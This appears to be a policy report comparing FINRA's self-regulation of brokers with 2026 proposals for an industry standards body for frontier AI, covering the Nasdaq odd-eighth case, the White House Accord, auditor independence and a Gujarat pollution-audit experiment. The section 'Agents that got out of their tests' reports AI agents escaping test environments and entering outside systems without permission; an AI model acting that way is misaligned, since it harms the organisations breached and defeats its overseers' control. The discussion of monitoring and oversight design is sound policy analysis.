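|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 246 | 375 | 25.2 |
| 2021 | 1 | 269 | 386 | 47.0 |
| 2022 | 7 | 227 | 328 | 26.2 |
| 2023 | 5 | 178 | 257 | 7.5 |
| 2024 | 4 | 182 | 354 | 24.0 |
| 2025 | 1 | 187 | 235 | 17.1 |

FINRA also imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, more than a third of it from one $26 million fine on the online broker Robinhood. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions that year, down from 552 in 2024 (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Expulsions used to be much more common. *FINRAs First Five Years* (Steinert-Threlkeld, 2012) reported 99 between 2007 and 2012, a period that included the financial crisis.

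These counts are a poor guide to performance, because penalties fall both when firms behave better and when the regulator investigates less thoroughly. Outside researchers have produced better evidence, and the most famous example nearly destroyed the NASD's reputation.

### Why Nasdaq dealers avoided odd eighths

The NASD used to own the Nasdaq stock market and police the dealers who traded on it. Each dealer quoted a bid, the price at which it would buy a share, and a higher ask, the price at which it would sell. The gap between the best bid and the best ask, called the spread, is income for dealers and a cost for investors. In the early 1990s dealers quoted most prices in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents.

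In *Why do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) studied 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in one, three, five or seven eighths. Quotes for similar shares on the older exchanges used the full range of eighths.

Suppose the best bid for a share is $20 and a dealer is willing to sell at $20⅛. An investor who buys 1,000 shares and immediately sells them loses $125. If no dealer will quote an odd eighth, the lowest possible ask above $20 is $20¼, and the same investor loses $250. Avoiding odd eighths therefore doubled the smallest possible spread.

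Christie and Schultz had no evidence of an agreement between the dealers, but they inferred that there might be one because they couldn't explain the pattern by trading volume or other ordinary causes of wide spreads. One reasonable objection was that popular shares had dozens of dealers, any of whom could have won customers by offering a better price. But brokers often sent their orders to a favoured dealer who promised to match the best price on the market, so a dealer who undercut the others might have won little extra business.

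Newspapers reported the findings in late May 1994. In a second paper, Christie, Harris and Schultz found that dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen began using odd eighths almost at once, and that spreads on those shares fell by nearly half. Nothing about the companies had changed that week, so the dealers' shift was hard to explain innocently.

In August 1996 the SEC published the report of its investigation into the NASD and the Nasdaq market. It found that dealers had followed a pricing convention and had harassed traders who broke it, sometimes by telephone. The NASD had known of evidence of the convention but had not investigated properly. It had also been lax in enforcing rules that required dealers to honour their quoted prices and report trades on time.

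The SEC blamed much of this on the dealers' influence over the NASD. Dealers sat on its committees, including disciplinary ones, and the NASD wanted Nasdaq to do well against the New York Stock Exchange. The NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. The Justice Department brought an antitrust case against 24 dealers, and investors settled with the industry for about $1 billion.

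The SEC had supervised the NASD throughout and had the power to rewrite its rules, but the problem was exposed only when two academics examined a database of price quotes. A government supervisor that relies mainly on a private regulator's reports can easily miss what that regulator has chosen not to look for.

### Separating the regulator from the market

In 1995 a committee under Warren Rudman, a former senator, advised the NASD to separate its regulatory work from the Nasdaq market. The following year the NASD put each into its own subsidiary with its own board. The settlement with the SEC also required people from outside the industry to hold at least half the seats on these boards, and gave professional staff more independence in deciding which cases to bring.

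This was only a partial separation, since both subsidiaries had the same parent. The NASD went further by selling Nasdaq between 2000 and 2006. FINRA's financial reserves originated from the proceeds. Investment returns on these reserves were $222.2 million in 2025, which makes FINRA somewhat less dependent on its members' fees.

The sale removed a clear conflict of interest, because the regulator of Nasdaq's dealers no longer profits from Nasdaq. It is much harder to say whether enforcement improved as a result. Spreads fell sharply in 1997, but *Effects of Market Reform on the Trading Costs and Depths of Nasdaq Stocks* (Barclay and colleagues, 1999) linked this to new SEC rules that let customers' own orders compete with dealers' quotes. Those rules probably saved investors more than the NASD's reorganisation did. Member firms still pay for FINRA and sit on its board, so the separation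 dealt with only one source of their influence.

### Brokers who offend again

FINRA runs BrokerCheck, a public website that shows a broker's employment history and any complaints or penalties. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used these records to follow everyone who worked as a financial adviser in the United States between 2005 and 2015. They counted events such as settled customer complaints, regulators' penalties, and dismissals after allegations.

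About 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15 percent did. Roughly a third of those with a record had offended more than once. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

About half of the advisers involved in misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year, often at a firm where more of their colleagues also had records of misconduct. Misconduct was more common at firms that served ordinary households and in areas with many elderly people. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms in effect specialise in customers who don't check advisers' records.

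This doesn't prove that FINRA is failing. A settled complaint may be unfounded, because firms sometimes pay to avoid the cost of a hearing, and nobody knows how many brokers would cheat customers if FINRA didn't exist. Still, FINRA held the records that identified the riskiest brokers, and many of them kept working. It might have acted against repeat offenders earlier than it did.

BrokerCheck also leaves out some complaints. A broker can ask FINRA's arbitrators to recommend expungement, or deletion, of a complaint that is false or clearly mistaken, and a court then confirms the decision. *Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) examines requests made between 2007 and 2016. Brokers who had won an expungement were more than three times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. If arbitrators had recommended deleting only false complaints, these brokers' later rate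 of misconduct should have been close to average.

The procedure helps explain this result. By the time of the request, the firm had often already paid the customer, who then had little reason to oppose the request, so the arbitrators heard only the broker's side. Since 2023, FINRA has required three specially trained arbitrators to agree unanimously in many of these cases, and state regulators can take part. These changes address the problem directly, though the study predates them.

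FINRA has also gained the power to label a high-risk firm "restricted". Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI*, reports that FINRA applied the label to no firms in the first year, while a consulting firm, SLCG, found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label. SLCG is not neutral, since it advises securities litigation firms, but zero is surprisingly low given the rate of repeat offending.

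Kahn also quotes Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who thinks that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. Lawyers cited in InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* calculated that formal actions against small firms had risen by more than 90 percent since 2020, while those against large firms had fallen by roughly 32 percent. Capture by large members could produce this pattern, but so could improved compliance at large firms, and the count doesn't adjust for how often each group broke the rules.

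### When a private body may govern

Under the private non-delegation doctrine, American courts allow a private body to help the government regulate only under real government supervision. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest. In 1940 it upheld a law under which private boards proposed coal prices, because a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

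FINRA's critics combine this doctrine with the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which governs how officers of the United States are appointed. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* describes the resulting dilemma. If FINRA is private, it may have too much power with too little supervision, but if it is part of the government, its hearing officers exercise federal power although no federal official appointed them.

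The leading case concerns Alpine Securities, a Utah broker that raised a fee from $100 a year to $5,000 a month. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had overcharged customers and taken their securities. The panel expelled the firm and ordered it to stop charging the fees. Alpine's appeal suspended the expulsion but not the order. FINRA then accused Alpine of breaking the order more than 35,000 times and began a fast-track case to expel it immediately. Under FINRA's rules, an appeal to the SEC would not have delayed this second expulsion.

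In November 2024 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An expelled firm has to close, and according to the Yale Journal on Regulation, a later victory at the SEC could not reverse the closure. The ruling was narrow and preliminary. The court let the fast-track hearing go ahead and left the Appointments Clause question open. One of the three judges, Justin Walker, would have stopped the hearing too.

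FINRA changed its rules so that the SEC can review a fast-track expulsion before it takes effect. In April 2026, District Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of Alpine's case. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, she held that FINRA is a private entity, so the Appointments Clause does not apply, and that the SEC supervises it closely enough. She also held that her court lacked jurisdiction over Alpine's claim to a jury trial.

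That claim may be the more serious threat. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the SEC must go before a jury when it seeks fines for fraud. Eric Smith, whom FINRA had banned for life and ordered to repay more than $130,000, asked the Sixth Circuit appeals court to apply the same reasoning to FINRA. He lost in March 2026 because he had not raised the argument at the SEC, but the majority suggested that he might otherwise have had a right to a jury. Judge Murphy added that FINRA's defenders rely on a long tradition of voluntary membership, which ended in 1983. Brokers now have to join in order to work, so they have not freely given up the right to a jury.

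The court refused to rehear Smith's case in July (Bantz, 2026, *6th Circ. Won't Rehear Mark Cuban-Backed FINRA Challenge*). In October a broker whom FINRA had penalised asked the Supreme Court to consider FINRA's power to impose fines (Corso, 2026, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*).

The same dispute affects proposals to create a similar body for frontier AI. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional and that such a body would therefore be too. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which is asking the D.C. Circuit to overturn a FINRA penalty in another case. His argument relies on the Appointments Clause, which concerns who may hold federal power, so closer supervision of the body's decisions would not fully answer it.

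An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner replies that a private body could test models and recommend action while a federal department kept the power to rewrite binding rules and reviewed serious penalties before they took effect. This would probably satisfy the D.C. Circuit's 2024 ruling. Whether it answers Morgan's objection depends on how much the private body does by itself, since examining and prosecuting firms may also count as exercising federal power. Judge Howell's decision supports the reply, but other courts don't have to follow it. The article also suggests starting with voluntary membership, which would avoid much of Judge Murphy's concern.

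### How closely does the SEC supervise?

The SEC's formal powers over FINRA are extensive, but its use of them can be slow. In 2021 a company that sells annuities asked the SEC to change FINRA's arbitration rules, arguing that they conflicted with federal law. The SEC refused. In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit sent the matter back because the SEC had not given a reasoned explanation, according to Orrick's *D.C. Circuit remands SEC’s denial of FINRA arbitration rule challenge* (2026).

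Frank Black, a North Carolina broker, waited four years for the SEC to decide his appeal against FINRA sanctions of just over $70,000, and then two more while both bodies reconsidered part of the case. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, which wants the courts to end FINRA's enforcement powers, gives these figures in its statement *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026). The group also argues that the SEC hardly supervises FINRA's investigations while they are under way, and that SEC commissioners usually don't know about them.

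Some members of Congress would rather have the SEC do the work itself. The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* describes a bill that would transfer FINRA's rule-making, examinations and enforcement to the agency. One industry executive welcomed the idea because the SEC has fewer rules, but that gives investors little reason to support it. The SEC also lost hundreds of employees in 2025, and it would have to take over the work of an organisation that has almost 4,000 staff and costs taxpayers nothing.

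From the 1960s, the SEC directly regulated brokers who chose not to join the NASD. Congress ended that programme in 1983, when it made membership compulsory.

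## The plan for an industry standards body for frontier AI in the United States

FINRA became a popular model for governing frontier AI in 2026. In April, Thomas (2026) proposed in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that Congress create a similar body for AI developers. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own, reportedly without the government supervisor that FINRA has. The White House has obtained voluntary safety promises from six companies, but no federal law requires a company to have a model tested before release. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's review from late November, notes that several bills in Congress would require independent audits or testing before release, but none has become law.

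### Agents that got out of their tests

Much of the pressure for common rules came from AI agents that entered other organisations' computers. During a safety test, a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed outside systems without permission. Meta has also disclosed a testing incident. Another OpenAI agent infiltrated an Australian government health website.

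The Hugging Face and Claude incidents happened during testing, when a company may not yet have a finished model to submit for outside review. A standards body that looks at models only in the last few weeks before release could therefore miss such incidents.

### From the June order to a stalled draft

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before public release. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that he was reacting to the models' cybersecurity risks. The order was a change of direction for an administration that had mostly been removing AI rules. The White House's fact sheet on the new order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still lists a December 2025 order against "inconsistent and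 costly" state AI laws among the president's achievements.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, already evaluates some frontier models. It also works with the National Science Foundation on standards for AI agents, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. But outside evaluators can test only what a developer lets them see. Companies grant this access at their own discretion, one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

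The government also used a much blunter tool, export controls, which the Commerce Department imposed when Anthropic released a model called Fable 5, forcing the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations, according to Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. Officials could stop a model without a new law, but only by improvising, which gave other developers little idea how to avoid the same treatment.

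Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal AI governance that month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an agency like the FAA that could block a release. That would give a public regulator the main power from the start, although the FAA itself leaves much of its checking to manufacturers. Google preferred the FINRA structure.

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposes a federally overseen standards body funded mostly by industry. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier. The developer would share the model for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test it for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, working with federal agencies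 and the national laboratories where national security was involved. It could also look for signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards.

Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Developers would help write the early tests, but the body would eventually create its own and keep them secret so developers could not train their models to pass them.

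Hassabis leaves important points open. He does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. If developers had a large say, they could delay the date when the body gained power over them. He says the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, who let others download and modify their models, but he does not promise that public members would outnumber industry members, as they do on FINRA's board. The phrase "up to 30 days" also sets no minimum, so a company in a hurry might offer a week.

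Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan, developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for a regulator that would be modelled on FINRA and report to the SEC. Officials drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but it did not win enough support inside the administration.

*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives a fuller account, summarising reporting by the technology publication The Information. According to unnamed sources, the draft stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

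### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Amodei called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to unnamed sources cited in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies, and said the idea came from Hassabis's proposal.

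On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. The Information attributed all these details to unnamed sources. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that The Next Web, also a technology publication, had not verified them.

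If the sources are right, the Authority would support third-party testing before release and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also define how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certify outside auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to keep up and wanted additional tests, but 李 reports that the group had not settled how to divide the work with CAISI.

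The group had also discussed possible leaders, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes or Christiano would bring expertise in testing, but Christiano's role at the OpenAI Foundation shows how hard it may be to find experts with no connection to a developer.

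The reports do not describe any enforcement powers, so it isn't clear how the Authority would deal with a company that broke its rules. They also say that Meta and many open-source developers would probably be outside the Authority's first round of evaluations, though their models might come under its standards later if they became capable enough.

The Authority would resemble the Frontier Model Forum more than FINRA, because the reported plan gives it no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. It might still be useful, since common reporting rules would help developers learn from each other's incidents. But one person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and politicians sometimes create new bodies to respond to public worry.

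There is also a case for the companies going ahead on their own, because they can set up a private body much faster than Congress can pass a law. The Live Science article on INPO argues that AI companies, like nuclear operators, are hostages of one another. This argument seems most persuasive for visible accidents that the public would blame on the whole industry. Shared exposure gives a company less reason to delay a profitable model because of a risk that may never materialise.

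### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement aimed at easing Americans' fears about the technology. Zuckerberg and Huang, who had reportedly helped stop the draft order, both signed.

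The Accord asks companies that train or deploy frontier models to have four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, including for signs that they are hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure somebody acts on the findings.

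If a model escapes its test environment and starts probing a hospital's website, the monitoring system should raise an alarm and the company should stop the test. If no alarm sounds, the internal team should find out why. The auditor, who might have tried to trigger the alarm months earlier, should report any weakness to the board committee. These checks could have caught some of the problems behind the year's incidents, and they apply during training, long before a 30-day review would begin. But if the board knows about a weakness and accepts the risk, the Accord gives nobody outside the company the power to overrule it.

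The Accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the companies as saying they are committed to the controls "regardless of whether this is required".

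On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Its four leaders include Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The task force adopted a charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

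Members of the task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on some dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the White House's summary:

| Deadline | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing controls that monitor models' behaviour |
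| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates are useful because outsiders can at least check whether each company has hired an auditor. Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against except each company's own plans. The companies committed to having the standards by the deadline, but the date for the board meeting is only a target. The summary includes no penalty for missing a date, and a company could meet all four deadlines with weak standards and a friendly auditor.

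The best evidence on whether companies keep such promises comes from a similar set that the Biden administration obtained in 2023. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* describes some progress a year later, for example on cybersecurity and on tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. Companies had made less progress on reporting their models' abilities publicly. FedScoop also points out that they might have taken many of these steps anyway. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 of the companies whether they would keep their commitments, and only some said they would.

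### How a supervised body could work

In July Thomas detailed how Congress could create a version with legal force. Any developer that maintained a model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations would have to join, the same threshold Belfield proposed for public approval. The supervising agency could change the threshold. This is a sensible safeguard, because the threshold determines which companies are bound by the rules and vote on them, and existing members could otherwise set it to suit themselves.

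A hypothetical case from Thomas's April article shows how the system would work. A developer's new model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk. The rules then require the developer to run further tests and submit the results. If the results are poor, the developer must improve its safeguards or withhold the model. If it releases the model anyway, the private body can suspend the model and fine the developer. If the private body does nothing, the government supervisor can go to court itself.

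Thomas would also let the supervisor ask the private body for a rule on a particular subject by a fixed date, and let the supervisor write the rule if the response was inadequate. Without this threat, it would be easiest for the members to write one set of rules that barely satisfied the law and never improve them.

Choosing a supervisor for the private body is hard because the SEC knows how to oversee private regulators but cannot judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Thomas would instead build the supervisor around CAISI's testing staff and separate them from NIST, which is not a regulator. Since the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, he argues that no federal agency could be fully protected from politics, so he relies on the private body's board for independence.

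Independent members would outnumber industry members on that board by two or three. Developers would elect the industry members, but a new independent member would need majority support from the sitting members of each group. With seven independent and five industry members, for instance, a candidate for an independent seat would need at least four independent votes and three industry votes. This prevents developers from filling the independent seats with their friends, but it also lets three industry members reject anyone they consider too strict. Thomas thinks requiring both groups' approval is the best way to find people the industry will respect. That may be true, but the public also needs its representatives to have other qualities.

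Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer on the body's staff would cost about $1 million a year, and he doubts that Congress would ever let a civil servant earn that much. This is a large part of his argument for a private body. He would fund it through a charge on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. He proposes this so that no single developer could threaten to withdraw its contribution. The charge would probably reduce the largest developers' influence less than he hopes, since they buy a great deal of computing power and Google also sells it.

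Thomas expects members to support enforcement because each would want its rivals closely scrutinized. But he expects only about a dozen members, compared with more than 3,000 at FINRA, and a few companies that meet regularly could just as easily agree to be lenient with one another. Thomas accepts that so few members would concentrate power, and wants strong protection for whistleblowers and a supervisor willing to step in. A supervisor can, though, watch a dozen companies much more closely than it can watch thousands.

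Foreign models are harder to govern. Thomas would not let Chinese companies vote on American rules, and would bar American cloud companies from offering Chinese models that had not passed the same tests. Open models would go on a public register after testing, and a business that used one would have to declare that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. A determined individual could still download an unapproved model.

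### Separating the money from the rules

Nguyen and colleagues think a body like FINRA could work, but they worry about companies paying for their own evaluation. Before the 2008 financial crisis, firms that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave high ratings to many bonds that later failed. FINRA addresses this conflict of interest with a board that has a public majority. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the public members' interests can change.

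They would split the work into three parts with separate funding. A neutral body that takes no money from AI companies would define "safe" and "tested". The companies would pay for shared testing tools, which an organisation such as MLCommons could maintain. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. For example, RAND, a research institute with experience of classified work, could examine security risks alongside the Center for Democracy & Technology, the civil liberties group that helped edit Do Not Track.

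This division deals directly with the conflict of interest, because a developer that disliked a strict definition of safety could not cut the budget of the people who wrote it. The plan's weak point is that Nguyen and colleagues do not say who would supply the neutral money. If Congress supplied it, the body would depend on the annual appropriations that Thomas wanted to avoid, and a charity might lose interest.

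They also want companies to promise money and access together for several years, so that no company can quietly withdraw either. Access should include models that a company uses only internally. Thomas's rules would also cover these models, but the review Hassabis describes is tied to a release date.

A national standards body for AI would hold information that FINRA never handles. Its examiners might discover, for example, that a model can find weaknesses in military systems. Its early access to every major model would also make it an obvious target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which findings to publish, which to share only with the developer, and which to classify. Without such rules, security agencies could gradually classify more of the results, and the public would learn less about the models it uses.

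The Council on Foreign Relations article also recommends that the body reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups. Otherwise, countries such as Japan and South Korea would have little reason to accept certificates from an American organisation funded by American companies.

### One body or several?

The Cato Institute objects to giving one private body all these jobs. It expects the government to tighten its control over a body this powerful, as it did with stockbrokers. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. Congress's 1975 reforms ended that restraint. Cato calls this a dilemma, because the constitutional limits on private power that FINRA's critics cite require close supervision, but that supervision brings back the delays self-regulation was meant to avoid.

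Cato proposes a group of smaller private bodies, each under an agency that already has expertise in the subject. One that tested for hacking risks might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one that tested for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would define which models the system covers and set minimum standards for every evaluator. Either only a federal agency could block a release or impose a serious penalty, or a private body's decision to do so would take effect only after prompt government review. Congress could also set deadlines for these reviews and allow a release with temporary safeguards during an appeal.

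Limiting private bodies to testing and advice would make their legal position easier to defend. But the division by subject suits some risks better than others. No existing agency is clearly responsible for an AI agent that escapes from a test, and a general-purpose model might need approval from several bodies at once. Cato also admits that companies might look for the most lenient evaluator, which is also a weakness of Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets.

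The main designs differ most in who can stop a release:

| Design | Who writes the rules | Who tests | Who pays | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | A standards body under federal oversight | The body, with federal agencies and outside auditors | Mostly industry | Nobody at first; later, a model that fails could not enter the US market |
| Thomas | A private body, with government approval | The private body | Charge on suppliers of computing power | The private body, with a federal supervisor behind it |
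| Nguyen and colleagues | A neutral body | Public interest institutions | Neutral money for the rules, industry for shared tools | Not specified |
| Cato Institute | Several private bodies, above a federal minimum | Competing private evaluators | Not specified | A federal agency |
| Standards Authority (unnamed sources) | The Authority | Third parties, perhaps also the Authority | Not reported | No powers reported |
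| White House Accord | The companies | Each company and the auditor it hires | Each company | The company itself |

### A cartel, or a safety agreement?

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors about what they sell and when. Suppose three developers each have a model ready in March. If a standards body publishes a test for hacking ability and each company decides for itself how to respond to its result, the companies are still competing. If they instead agree that none of them will release before June, customers wait three more months for better products, and the agreement starts to look like the cartel that Gavoor warned about.

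Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow, or "pace", development. The firm adds that the Accord may raise similar concerns because the signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards. Without legal protection, Hassabis's proposal would be even more exposed to such lawsuits, since his standards body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

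Government supervision would help with antitrust law as well as with enforcement. Thomas argues that rival brokers can agree on standards through FINRA without breaking antitrust law because Congress built the system into a statute, and he wants a similar exception for AI. He suggests that, until Congress acts, the president use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and protect those companies from antitrust liability. The planned Authority would have neither protection if it went ahead as reported. It could probably publish tests and reporting rules fairly safely, but a collective decision to delay a model would be much riskier.

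The FTC is in an unusual position because it helps enforce antitrust law while its chairman, Ferguson, co-leads the task force that coordinates the Accord. His role may reassure the companies, but it does not exempt them from that law, and private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still bring their own cases.

Smaller companies have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said he was not against rules for AI, and that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Consistent with this, Cohere later joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security in November, which commits companies to common technical standards and some independent testing, according to BetaKit's *Government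 of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Six governments also signed, but the United States, Google and Meta did not.

Thomas doubts that large developers could use safety rules to keep out new ones, because compliance costs little compared with the billions of dollars already needed for a frontier model. This addresses only part of Gomez's complaint. The founders could still choose a test that their own models do well on, or require a safeguard that an open-source developer cannot provide once others have downloaded its model. Thomas's plan for public comment and government approval of each rule would give such companies a chance to object. The reported Authority has not yet offered them anything similar, although its membership rules are still undecided.

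### The case for binding law

Other critics think any voluntary system is too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry". Bill Gates has also said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. Thomas partly agrees with them. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee because it did not want to be bound by a promise that its competitors had not made, and OpenAI responded to similar pressure by cutting the time it spent testing models before release. A voluntary body would not remove that pressure, because a company that found the rules too burdensome could leave.

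Thomas's reply to supporters of direct regulation is mainly political. Developers want Congress to override conflicting state rules, and safety advocates want rules that companies must obey. He thinks neither side can pass its preferred law alone, but that a supervised private body with compulsory membership could give each side something. The stalled draft order suggests that this deal is harder to make than he expected, since two of the industry's most powerful executives strongly opposed even a public-private regulator.

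LaForge and Orr (2026), in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, suggest a way to get binding rules without waiting for the US government. Countries such as India, Japan and Brazil could join the European Union in making access to their markets conditional on independent audits and testing before release. An American developer might ignore one small country but would find it hard to give up all of these customers. Their proposal depends on governments with different interests agreeing on the tests, which LaForge and Orr acknowledge will be difficult. They want these countries to prepare a joint safety agenda before the Geneva AI Summit in June 2027.

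## Outside auditors: what makes them honest, and the new state laws for AI

Each company that signed the White House Accord is due to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can also replace one it dislikes, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state.

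### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney emissions, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

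On paper the system had strong safeguards. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports and fine or close plants that broke the rules.

Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Most of the plants made textiles, and auditing a textile plant properly cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants in the ordinary system paid 24,000 on average. Many auditors therefore probably didn't take all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

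The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half kept the ordinary system in 2009 and 2010. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- A random draw decided which auditor the plant had to use.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check, but the visits were a surprise.
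- In the second year, accuracy affected pay. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked plants in the ordinary system, where the auditors did not expect it. Auditors there had reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but 59 percent of the back-checks were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. In the back-checks, 19 percent of readings fell in that range.

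Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings in the ordinary system falsely showed that the plant complied. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80 percent. Under the new rules, 39 percent of the particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the back-checks, so some cheating probably continued.

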